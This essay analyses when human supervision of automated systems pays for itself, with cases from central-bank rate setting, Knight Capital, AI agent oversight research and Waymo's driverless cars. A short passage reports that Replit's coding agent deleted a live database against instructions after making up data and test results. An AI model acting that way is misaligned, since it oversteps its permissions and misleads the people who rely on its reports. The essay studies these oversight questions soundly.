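Central banks took up machine learning well before chatbots became popular. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes models that look for errors in the data that banks submit. Other models estimate economic growth before the official figures come out, or turn social media posts about prices into a daily measure of expected inflation.

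Some of these models now help to prepare rate decisions. Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) has used one that draws on 60 economic variables to give a range for future inflation. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ranges with the ECB's projections for 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the range was mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only two quarters, and the comparison comes from the bank that built the model.

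The Czech National Bank has run a more direct comparison since 2023. Its economists forecast quarterly growth using all the bank's models and their own judgment, while a single machine-learning model forecasts it from the same data on the same day. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports average errors of 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the machine, a gap too small to separate them over so few quarters. The bank's governor expects the machine to be more accurate soon, though a human remains the judge for now.

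People still set interest rates. Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the Bank of Russia, said in April 2026 that AI helps with routine work and initial analysis but that specialists draw the final conclusions, according to www1.ru's *Nabiullina sets boundaries for AI* (2026). finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60% of central banks surveyed by OMFIF, a forum for central banks and public investors, said AI didn't yet support their core operations. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) adds that the banks furthest ahead with AI are also the most uneasy about it, partly because it often misreads unusual situations. A more recent BIS survey found that adoption had become widespread, according to Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence*, but that doesn't mean any bank lets AI set rates.

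BusinessLIVE's *Central banks 'must prepare for profound impact of AI'* (2024) reported that the BIS advised against doing so that year. FinTech Magazine Africa's *Central Banks Urged to Prepare For Profound Impact of AI* (2025) repeats the two reasons that Cecilia Skingsley, a senior BIS official, gave: the models were untested and sometimes made things up, and "We prefer to hold humans accountable." Better models weaken the first reason, but the second would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

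### Why the cost hardly matters

Suppose a rate-setting committee and its staff cost $300 million a year, and a serious policy error costs 1% of a $30 trillion economy, which is about the size of the American one. The loss is then $300 billion. Counting each year as one operation, the break-even risk reduction is:

Δ* = $300 million / $300 billion = 1 in 1,000

The committee pays for itself if it prevents one such error in a thousand years. The $300 million figure is an illustration, but the table shows that the conclusion holds even if the figure changes greatly. The last two rows use an economy of $350 billion, roughly the size of the Czech Republic's, and assume that each employee costs $100,000 a year. The Czech National Bank had 1,439 positions in 2025, according to its governor (Michl, 2026, *Governor's Lecture at MIT*).

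| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Loss from one error | The committee must prevent one error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $300 million | $300 billion | 1,000 years |
| Costs more than three times higher | $1 billion | $300 billion | 300 years |
| Error costs only 0.1% of output | $300 million | $30 billion | 100 years |
| Small country, board and staff of 150 | $15 million | $3.5 billion | 233 years |
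| Small country, everyone at the central bank | $144 million | $3.5 billion | 24 years |

The last row is the only one in which human supervision would need to produce a large benefit to justify its cost. That row is unrealistic, because most of a central bank's employees would still have work to do if a formula set the interest rate. Somebody would also have to maintain the formula and its data, so automation would save less than the full cost in the other rows too.

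The sign of Δ matters far more. Suppose a formula would make a serious error once in 20 years, and a committee with the power to overrule it would prevent 60% of those errors, or three a century. The committee would be worth $3 billion a year if its own misjudgments caused two serious errors a century, but would do $3 billion of harm a year if they caused four. Salaries of $300 million are a tenth of either amount.

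### The case for rules

The best-known argument against discretion is about temptation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a central bank free to choose each year's policy will produce too much inflation even if it is competent and means well. Robert Barro and David Gordon put the idea into a simple model in 1983. In their model, the central bank tries to minimise:

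½ × a × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the gain when inflation is higher than people expected (πᵉ), because wages agreed in advance then buy less and hiring becomes cheaper. Once people have signed their contracts, πᵉ is fixed and the bank does best by choosing inflation of b / a. But people can work this out before they sign, so they expect b / a and there is no surprise. If a is 1 and b is 4, the country gets 4% inflation every year and no extra jobs. A bank bound by a zero-inflation rule would do better, because people would believe the rule.

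Harm of this kind occurs steadily rather than in rare accidents. If the extra inflation costs 0.1% of output a year, the annual loss is $30 billion, the same as the expected loss from a one-in-ten yearly chance of the serious error in the example.

One reply is that central bankers don't feel the temptation. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, wrote that he had never felt it and didn't think his colleagues had either. Inflation also fell in most rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, although hardly any of them adopted a mechanical rule. Instead, governments made central banks independent or gave them an inflation target. So the argument against a committee is strong if its members want to please politicians, but much weaker if they have secure jobs and a clear target.

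Politicians do try to influence central banks, though. White House tapes recorded Richard Nixon pressing the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, and the Fed eased policy before the 1972 election. Kazinnik and Sinclair note that it is still unclear whether Burns gave in or agreed with Nixon anyway.

Other evidence for rules comes from comparing periods. Alex Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan (2014) used the data that officials had at the time to divide about half a century of American history into periods when the Fed stayed close to a rule and periods when it strayed. Inflation and unemployment were better when the Fed stayed close, and the difference was clearest for Taylor's original formula.

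This may not be a measurement of h, because the causation may run the other way. Committees depart from rules when the economy is in trouble. After the 2008 crisis, some versions of the rule called for rates well below zero. The Fed couldn't set rates that low, so it was bound to depart from those versions while unemployment was high.

The inflation of 2021 is harder for defenders of discretion to explain. By the end of that year, US inflation without food and energy was about 5%. Taylor's rule would then set the interest rate at 8.5%, even with no output gap, but the Fed kept its rate close to zero until March 2022. A rate of 8.5% might have caused a deep recession, but the Fed would have started raising rates sooner if it had followed a formula.

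### The case for judgment

A formula responds only to the numbers in it. When the Fed held an emergency meeting on 15 March 2020, the latest figures were from before the pandemic, with unemployment at 3.5%, so Taylor's rule gave no basis for a cut. The committee could see shops and airports closing, and it cut the rate by a full percentage point. This is the clearest example of a rescue in monetary policy. Supporters of rules can reply that a better formula would use faster data, such as the weekly electricity and lorry traffic figures in the Czech model, or include an exception for emergencies, though somebody would have to decide when there was an emergency.

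Relationships that held in the past can also change. In 1996 the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, resisted calls to raise rates because he suspected that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed. Inflation stayed low, and he appears to have been right. The present investment boom raises a similar problem. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin, warns that AI affects supply and demand at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether an economy is overheating. A formula with a fixed neutral rate would miss such a change. A committee could notice it, but could also wrongly conclude that one had happened.

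The third argument is that the data are unreliable. Statisticians revise growth figures for years, and estimates of the output gap change even more. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that Taylor's rule produces quite different interest rates with the data available at the time than with the revised data. In the 1970s officials thought the economy was far below its potential, so a committee following the rule might also have kept rates too low. Tests that use revised data are therefore weaker evidence for a rule. But committee members read the same unrevised figures, so this argument favours the committee only if its members can tell which figures to distrust.

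The Czech National Bank's board recently overruled the bank's main economic model. When Aleš Michl became governor in July 2022, inflation was 17.5% and the bank's interest rate was 7%. The model's recommended rates ranged from 8% to more than 10%. The new board thought that most of the inflation came from imported energy and goods, and that the model didn't account for companies increasingly borrowing in euros. It held the rate at 7% and argued publicly for a strong currency. Inflation reached the 2% target in February 2024.

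The override appears to have succeeded, but Michl is describing his own decision, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2023 with a rate of 10%. He also says that falling world prices were crucial. A BIS working paper he cites attributes 85% of the ups and downs in Czech inflation to global factors, which suggests that the choice of rate mattered less than the argument about it implies.

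Michl thinks human judgment did worse in the years before. In his view, the bank's earlier leaders were so afraid of falling prices that they kept rates below inflation for over a decade and deliberately weakened the currency from 2013 to 2017, which helped to cause the problem his board had to solve. If he is right about both periods, the bank's history includes an example of r and an example of h.

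A committee is also least likely to correct a formula's mistake when both rely on the same bad forecast. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* compares year-ahead forecasts for the worst of the inflation, from spring 2021 to early 2023. The typical error was 10.0 percentage points for financial analysts, 8.4 for the bank's core model and 7.9 for OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024. o1's error was this large even though it may have had an unfair advantage. The researchers asked it to pretend that it was in the past, but its training data probably covered some of what came next. Newer models may do better, but a committee will probably also miss a surprise that the analysts, the core model and the language model all miss.

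The evidence for judgment is strongest in sudden crises, when the news is obvious and the formula's data are out of date. It is much weaker for ordinary meetings, where a committee departs from a rule by half a point because its members read the economy differently.

### Why history can't settle the sign

Airlines could use a few million flights to learn what a second pilot adds. The Fed has usually had only eight scheduled rate decisions a year to learn from, and it may have fewer from now on. Central Banking reports that the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, is replacing some rate-setting meetings with strategy meetings that include no vote on the rate.

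Showing that a policy causes a serious error less than once in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without one, by the rule of three. Distinguishing a policy with a 5% yearly chance of a serious error from one with a 4% chance would take nearly 7,000 years of data on each, by the usual statistical standards. A hundred countries, half of them following each policy, could supply that data in about 140 years if their economies were independent, but the pandemic and the energy shock hit almost all of them at once.

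Each decision also takes a year or more to have its full effect on inflation, and by then the committee has made several others, so economists can't easily tell which one mattered.

Even decades later, economists may not agree on which decision was right. Taylor blames the Fed for keeping rates below his rule between about 2002 and 2005, which he thinks contributed to the housing boom. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, replied in 2010 that the rule gives rates close to the actual ones if it uses forecasts of inflation instead of past inflation. Whether the Fed departed from the rule in those years therefore depends on which measure of inflation is used. Anyone estimating r or h would first have to settle such disputes about which decisions were failures.

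Forecasts are easier to evaluate than policy decisions because everyone eventually learns what growth and inflation were. Given enough quarters, the Czech comparison can therefore show whether economists or a machine forecast better, but comparing a committee with a formula may not show which sets policy better.

### A simulated committee

If history offers too few decisions, researchers can try to simulate more. Kazinnik and Sinclair built a simulated FOMC from twelve AI agents, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Each agent plays a real member, based on that person's biography, past leanings and recent speeches, and receives the economic data that was available before the meeting.

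Each agent first recommends a rate and gives a confidence level. The agents discuss the economy, then the rate, adjusting their views as they go. The chair proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority votes against it, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

The researchers ran this for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026 and compared the results with what the Fed did. They also tried three simpler methods: combining the same agents' opinions with a mechanical voting model, always predicting no change, and using a version of the Taylor rule.

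| Method | Average miss, all meetings (percentage points) | Average miss, 74 meetings when the Fed moved | Correct on raise, cut or hold, all meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.08 | 0.13 | 91% |
| Same opinions, combined mechanically | 0.08 | 0.14 | 93% |
| No change | 0.13 | 0.37 | 66% |
| Taylor rule | 0.40 | 0.35 | 28% |

GPT-4o can recall the outcome of 97% of these meetings if asked directly, so its decisions might have come from memory instead of reasoning. But its average error was about the same for the 22 meetings after its training data ended, and several of its largest errors were at famous meetings whose outcomes it could recall. At the emergency meeting of March 2020, it cut the rate by about a third of a percentage point, while the Fed cut it by a full point.

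Discussion barely changed the forecasts, and the average error fell very slightly without it. Leaving out the chair's opening or the first round of discussion raised dissent by about 40%, so discussion seems to help the agents agree but not to bring them closer to the Fed's decision.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the simulation for experiments that nobody could run on a real committee. In one, the President wants a rate one percentage point lower and controls the chair's proposal. The other members vote it down, and the rate hardly changes. But if the President campaigns in public, the members' own views shift by about a tenth of what he asks for. The first result depends partly on a rule the researchers wrote into the simulation, that the median replaces a rejected proposal. Still, that result illustrates one way a group might lower h compared with a single decision-maker.

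In the most striking experiment, the researchers invented a period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, and replaced four of the committee's twelve members. When the replacements were former officials known for worrying about inflation, the committee had raised the rate to 4.06% by the end of the year, but when they were former officials who worried more about jobs, it had cut the rate to 2.38%, given the same data. These rates are 1.68 points apart, so at least one of the committees missed the best rate, whatever it was, by 0.84 points or more. If real committees behave like this, there is no single r or h for "human judgment", because both depend on whom the President appoints.

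None of this shows that AI agents could replace the committee, because the test scores them on how closely they match the Fed. An agent that copied every Fed decision, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score. For the same reason, the Taylor rule's poor result shows only that the Fed didn't follow it. The same limit applies to *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), whose simulated committee predicted 93.75% of the Fed's decisions in 2023 and 2024.

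The agents also start every meeting from the Fed's actual rate and last statement, so they never face the results of their own earlier decisions. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an ECB economist commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, notes that accuracy was "much lower" without this information. He adds that real committees also decide what to tell the public and whether to buy bonds, and that their members don't all read the same sources. A more basic problem is that the agents take their opinions from people's speeches about interest rates, and if machines replaced those people, there would soon be no new speeches to learn from.

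The system in *Synthetic FOMC* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) has only a short record of predicting real future meetings. An unfinished version predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed held both times. The finished version got both right, but only after the meetings had taken place. Since July, the researchers have been publishing each forecast before the meeting. Their slides present the agents as a way to study how committees work, "not as replacements for policymakers".

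### Who answers for the rate

If nobody can establish the sign of Δ, other reasons for keeping people matter more. Central banks are independent so that politicians can't push them into the inflation that Kydland and Prescott described. But this gives unelected officials power over everyone's mortgage and job prospects, and in return they have to explain themselves. The ECB, for example, answers mainly to the European Parliament. Keeping people preserves this accountability, because an algorithm can't appear before a committee of lawmakers or resign.

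This benefit belongs in B, and it doesn't need to be large. A cost of $300 million is less than a dollar a year for each American. If people value having a human decision-maker at that much, the committee is worth keeping even if Δ is zero. If the committee raised the yearly chance of the serious error by one percentage point, that would cost $3 billion, or about $9 per American, and people would have to value a human decision-maker much more to justify keeping it.

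Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that accountability requires the people involved to be able to understand, question and reject the rate a machine proposes, not just approve it. By the time a committee votes, AI may already have shaped the forecasts and the list of risks in front of it. She wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, what limits they found, whether anyone overruled it, and who took responsibility for using it.

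Her argument applies to some extent without AI, because committees have always relied on their staff's models. A proposal whose reasons nobody at the bank could explain would be new. A governor who told parliament "the model recommended it" would be accountable only in that parliament could blame them for the decision.

Asking committee members what rate they would choose and why, before they see the machine's proposal, is a better test of their supervision than counting how often they reject its proposals. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, the chair's proposal passes in 98% of meetings, largely because the chair listens first and proposes something the others can accept. If a committee approved 98% of a machine's proposals, that rate wouldn't show whether members had checked each one carefully or none of them.

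The accountability argument is also weaker against a simple formula than against an AI model, because anyone can check Taylor's rule with a calculator. If a legislature chose the formula and its inputs in public, voters would know whom to blame for a bad one, perhaps more easily than they do now, when twelve officials decide together and issue a carefully worded statement. Someone would still have to decide when to suspend the formula.

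### When there are only minutes to act

A committee supervising a formula that sets interest rates would have plenty of time to correct a bad decision. With eight meetings a year, members could change the rate after about six weeks, or sooner in an emergency. A rate that is wrong by a quarter of a point does little damage in six weeks, and the committee would find it harder to recognise the error than to correct it in time.

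When a payment system stops, everybody can see it, but there is little time to respond. The Fed's main system, Fedwire, moves more than $4 trillion on an average business day, or about $3 billion a minute. Delayed payments usually arrive later, so most of their value isn't lost, but a bank waiting for one may be unable to make its own payments. In February 2025 a hardware fault stopped the euro area's main payment system, T2, for several hours.

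Stopping payments is therefore only partly safe. Holding back one suspicious batch gives staff time to check it, but halting the whole system spreads the harm. Staff on duty need to know in advance which to do and how to switch to a backup.

Instant payments reach the recipient within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one, so only an automatic check can block a bad payment in time. Human reviewers also struggle with the volume of alerts. The BIS report says that often 95% or more of the alerts from ordinary money-laundering checks are false. Someone who reviewed 100 of these a day would find at most five worth pursuing, and would probably start dismissing them out of habit. AI that removed most of the false alerts could raise r by leaving the reviewer more time for the rest.

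Market operations, in which a central bank buys and sells bonds or lends to banks, can also go wrong within minutes. An order with an extra zero could move prices before anyone reads the confirmation, and Knight Capital's faulty software lost about $10 million a minute. Limits on order size would prevent the worst cases automatically. A person is more useful for catching orders that are within the limits but make no sense.

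The cost of these supervisors matters more than the committee's, because an outage does far less damage than a recession. To justify its cost, a round-the-clock post that costs $1 million a year would have to prevent a $50 million outage once every 50 years. A central bank can find out whether it does, because its systems handle huge numbers of payments, faults show up the same day, and everyone agrees on where the money should have gone. Engineers can also deliberately break a copy of the system, without warning the night shift, and time the recovery.

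## Choosing how much supervision to keep, and when to withdraw it

Partial supervision is cheaper than full supervision and is often the best choice, although disputes about pilots, conductors and committees are usually about whether to keep a person or do without one.

A company can put a supervisor on every machine or let one person watch several. It can keep someone on call who looks only when an alarm sounds. It can let the system run on its own but require approval for consequential actions, such as large payments. It can also have people check a sample of the work, or add an automated check for errors, such as a limit on order size or another AI model that reviews the output.

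### Comparing each option with the next cheapest

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for 2,000 hours a year each. Each year they do a million tasks together, and without supervision their failures would cost $10 million. Supervisors cost $60 an hour, and checking or approving a task takes six minutes. The table's figures for harm prevented are invented, and are net of any harm the supervisors cause. The last two columns compare each option with the next cheapest one worth having.

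| Option | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | $30,000 | $4 million | $30,000 | $4 million |
| Human check of a 1% sample | $60,000 | $1 million | $30,000 | −$3 million |
| Automated check, with one person on call for its alarms | $150,000 | $5 million | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Human approval of the riskiest 5% of tasks | $300,000 | $7 million | $150,000 | $2 million |
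| One supervisor for ten agents | $1.2 million | $7.5 million | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| One supervisor for each agent | $12 million | $8 million | $11.7 million | $1 million |

The company should choose human approvals over one supervisor for every ten agents. Compared with no supervision, the supervisors would prevent six times as much harm as they cost, but approvals would prevent almost as much harm for a quarter of the price. Moving from approvals to supervisors would cost another $900,000 and prevent only another $500,000 of harm.

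If the percentages stayed the same, one supervisor for ten agents would become worth the extra money once the agents' failures would cost more than $18 million a year. A supervisor for each agent would become worth it above $216 million a year.

The sample check does badly in the table because 99% of the work goes out unchecked. However, it shows how often the agents fail, which the company needs to know before it can fill in the other rows. A small sample may therefore be worth paying for even if it prevents very little harm.

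### When every machine needs help at once

One person can watch many machines if the machines rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each ask a remote team a question every two hours, and each answer takes half a minute. On average only about four people are busy, so a team of 20 is ample for normal demand. But if a power cut darkens the traffic lights and every car asks at once, the team can answer only 40 questions a minute, and the last car waits 25 minutes. Answering every car within a minute would take 500 people.

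Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has "fleet response" agents who respond to requests from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But some cars sent the agents a request for confirmation before crossing. These requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

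Adding staff might not have been enough, because some cars were blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote team deals with each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That is probably much cheaper than employing enough people for the worst hour of the year.

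AI agents have the same weakness, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model and a faulty update can affect them all at once. Before relying on a shared supervisor, the company should test how many simultaneous failures that person can handle and what the other agents do while they wait. Agents that pause safely need far fewer supervisors than agents that carry on.

### Minimizing three costs together

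Three papers from 2026 use mathematical models to work out how much supervision an AI system should have. They help organise the decision, but none measures how much harm a real supervisor prevents.

Srivastava and Sah add up the cost of running the automation, the cost of oversight and the expected loss from failures. In the notation used here, the total for each decision is:

total cost = automation cost + oversight cost + q × (1 − r) × L

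More automation lowers running and oversight costs but lets more failures through. The best level of automation is the point where a little more would add as much expected loss from failures as it saves in those costs. The framework is called Bayesian because a company can update its estimate of how often failures cause harm as it records more incidents.

In their worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures get through, and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15% get through, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so the lender gains a net $950,000 a month.

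All of these inputs are assumptions, and some are hard to believe. They imply that a lender with this system and little oversight would lose $50,000 on about one application in 39, or $15.3 million a year. The most important assumption is that reviewers catch 85% of failures. The failures would cost $1.5 million a month if all of them got through, so review pays for itself if it stops only an extra 7% of them. The case for review is therefore strong even if reviewers are much worse at catching failures than Srivastava and Sah assume, provided that failures are as common and expensive as they assume.

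The example also leaves out mistakes that the reviewers introduce. Nineteen such mistakes a month, about 2% of the 970 applications the AI handled correctly, would cancel the whole gain if each also cost $50,000. The example compares only two levels of oversight, so it can't show which level is best. Reviewing only the largest loans might prevent most of the loss for a fraction of the cost.

### What would have saved Knight Capital?

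Srivastava and Sah also apply their framework to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily in 45 minutes in 2012. They put the expected loss at $74 million with stronger oversight and $45 million with better testing, assuming that testing would have lowered the chance of failure from 98% to 10%. Yet they conclude that the firm should have shifted money from improving its software to controlling its use. Their figures don't support this, because testing gives the lower expected loss and they don't say what it would have cost.

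The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, is a better guide. It explains that a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. Old code on that server turned a small number of customer orders into millions. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, slightly more than the $440 million people usually quote.

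Knight had people who could have stepped in. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers developed the same fault.

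More people watching the same screen would probably have helped very little. At an average loss of $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost $50 million even if a supervisor had stopped everything after five minutes. The account had a $2 million limit. At their average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed it in about a second, so an automatic stop tied to that limit could have prevented almost all of the loss. The SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event. That check would have taken a second technician perhaps an hour, far less time than keeping a supervisor on duty every trading day.

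### What it costs to refer an agent's decisions to people

If an AI agent refers only its difficult decisions to a person, the company has to choose how difficult they should be. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of that choice. In simplified form, the cost of one case is:

cost = a × T + (p − a) × K + m × W

T is the number of decisions in the case, K is the number the agent refers to a person, and W is the number it decides wrongly itself. An automated decision costs a, a person's decision costs p, and a mistake costs m. Raising K lowers W.

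They tested the idea on a multinational company's records of about 250,000 purchases. Their simulated agent did what staff had usually done next in the same situation. It referred a decision to a person if the situation was rare, if staff had responded in many different ways, or if a lot of money was involved. The table shows the results for about 50,000 later purchases as the agent became more cautious.

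| Referrals per case | Cases completed safely | Extra referrals for each extra safe case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 45.2% | – |
| 2.26 | 49.6% | 8 |
| 3.02 | 55.6% | 13 |

Each improvement costs more than the last. If a referral costs $5 more than an automated decision, the most cautious setting is better than the middle one only if an unsafe case costs more than about $63.

The purchases were real, but the supervision was simulated. The researchers counted a case as safe if every step the agent took alone matched what staff had done. They treated every referred decision as correct, which assumes a supervisor who catches every error and never causes one. The agent was also far simpler than a modern AI model, so its low completion rates are weak evidence of what today's agents can do. The rising cost of each extra safe case is more likely to carry over to real systems.

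The study also found that referrals were spread across many cases. In one analysis, the agent could make 72% of decisions alone, but half of all purchases still needed a person at some point. A company that expected people to delay only 28% of its purchases would greatly underestimate how many would be delayed.

### Why dearer supervisors can mean more incidents

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines how one mistake by an AI agent can lead to another. A coding agent may misread a failed test, edit the wrong file, and then misread the result. In the paper's simulation, each incident temporarily raises the chance of more, and human checking weakens this effect. A program learns when a person should take over and when to hand control back, given the quality of the work, the risk and the cost of each.

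When the fixed cost of human control rose from 75% to 125% of its starting value, the program used people much less. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7%, and the average number of incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20. Incidents rose by about the same amount in runs that began with a person in charge.

Under the break-even formula, too, the best choice when supervision costs more is to buy less of it and accept more harm, so this isn't an error in the program. Making supervision cheaper, for example with tools that help supervisors check work faster, can therefore prevent incidents even if each supervisor is no better at spotting them.

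The size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumptions that checking works and that the supervisor learns of every incident straight away. They used real records only to test whether past incidents help predict later ones, and found that they do in 163 sessions by coding agents and 950 benchmark runs. This supports watching an agent more closely after it makes a mistake, but it doesn't show how many further mistakes a person would prevent.

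Yan and colleagues give the example of the company Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. There had been warning signs, since the agent had already made up data and test results. But they treat limits on what an agent can do as the first safeguard. An agent without permission to delete the database can't do so, even if its supervisor isn't paying attention.

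### Testing whether a supervisor can go

Withdrawing a supervisor works best as a planned test. Before the test begins, the company should write down how large Δ must be to justify keeping the supervisor, what counts as a harmful failure, and what would lead it to reinstate the supervisor. If it waits until the results are in, people could choose the threshold that gives the answer they want.

The supervisor then stays on duty but intervenes only to prevent harm, like the safety driver in a driverless car. The company uses its log and simulations to identify which interventions were needed. Many will have made no difference, for instance because the car was about to brake anyway.

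The rate of rescues that mattered is an estimate of q × r, and Δ can't be larger than q × r because any harm from the supervisor only reduces it. Suppose the post needs a Δ of at least 2 in a million to pay for itself. If the log shows one rescue that mattered after a million operations, the observed rate is below that threshold, but with so little data the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 4.7 in a million. If the log shows ten after ten million operations, the upper bound falls to 1.7 in a million, and the company can withdraw the post on cost-benefit grounds.

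A low count could also mean that the supervisor has become complacent and is missing failures. Those failures would show up as accidents during the test, or as near misses if the company looks for them. If there are many missed failures, the company needs a better machine or a better supervisor before it decides how much supervision to keep.

### Waymo's cars without safety drivers

Waymo tested its cars with safety drivers for years before it let the public ride with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

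The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the fall in injury crashes would be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

These comparisons show that the cars are safer than ordinary drivers. They don't directly show what a safety driver would add, because that would require comparing Waymo's cars with and without one. But as with lifts, the record without a supervisor shows the most harm a supervisor could prevent.

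At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the cars had about 182, of which about three were serious. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, the driver costs $2 a mile, or $543 million over the whole distance. Even a driver who prevented every crash would have cost about $3 million per crash. The three serious crashes account for only $43 million of the total, even if each is valued at $14.2 million, the American value of a life. The other crashes would have to cost an average of $2.8 million each, which is far too much for mostly minor injuries. Removing the safety driver on city streets was therefore right on cost-benefit grounds.

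That conclusion applies only to the driver in the car. Waymo's remote team was on duty throughout, so the crash rate doesn't show how the cars would do without any human help.

### Why the freeways were different

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from them. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into a stretch of road closed for construction, and describes a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Despite the article's title, the order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Its service on city streets continued.

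*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeways had been open to the cars in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so a test that counted only crashes would have missed the problem. Driving into a construction site is a harmful failure if nobody was hurt only because no worker was in the way.

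Stopping is also harder on a freeway. A car in difficulty can pull over on most city streets, but stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. And if the car doesn't recognise that a road is closed, nothing triggers a stop. An attentive person would usually notice the cones, so a safety driver's r may be high for this failure.

Crashes are more severe on freeways, and a safety driver costs less per mile there because the car covers more ground each hour. At $30 an hour and 50 mph, the driver costs 60 cents a mile, compared with $2 on city streets, so it could make sense to keep a safety driver on freeways and not on city streets. A company should therefore withdraw supervisors from one kind of operation at a time, beginning where the machine can stop safely.

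### Keeping a way back

Waymo could respond quickly to the California DMV's restriction because it still had trained supervisors. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists in the car. A company that had dismissed all its supervisors and removed their controls would have to choose between running an unsafe system and shutting it down.

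Keeping some trained staff in reserve can be worth the cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a company has to bring supervisors back, and that it loses $2 million for every month it can't operate. If hiring and training new people takes six months, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year. A small reserve that can restart the service after one month cuts this to $200,000, so it is worth up to $1 million a year.

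The company also has to check again after each important change to the system, including fixes. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction sites. Evidence that a fix works has to come from the new version of the system. Testing that version on real or simulated roadworks with a specialist on board would provide this evidence much sooner than waiting for another incident.

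New surroundings can affect safety as much as new software. Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so a good record in one city doesn't guarantee the same result in the next.

### Keeping people just in case

Sometimes a test can't show whether a supervisor is still needed, because the failure that people fear has never happened. Some argue for keeping human supervisors of AI anyway, as insurance against unforeseen failures, including a complete loss of human control over the systems.

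If losing control of AI would cost $10 trillion and a team of supervisors costs $10 million a year, the team only has to reduce the yearly chance of that loss by one in a million to be worth its cost, and nobody can show that it doesn't. But the same reasoning would justify a second team, a third, and almost any other precaution, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

Anyone who wants to fund a supervisor should be able to describe a failure, what the supervisor would notice, and how they would stop it in time. A drill can then test whether the supervisor could do this. Someone with a reliable way to shut the system down may be valuable even if they understand little of its work, but someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour, based on explanations written by the same AI, probably isn't. The funder should also compare the post with other ways to spend the money, such as tighter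 permissions or a separate system that can stop the first one.

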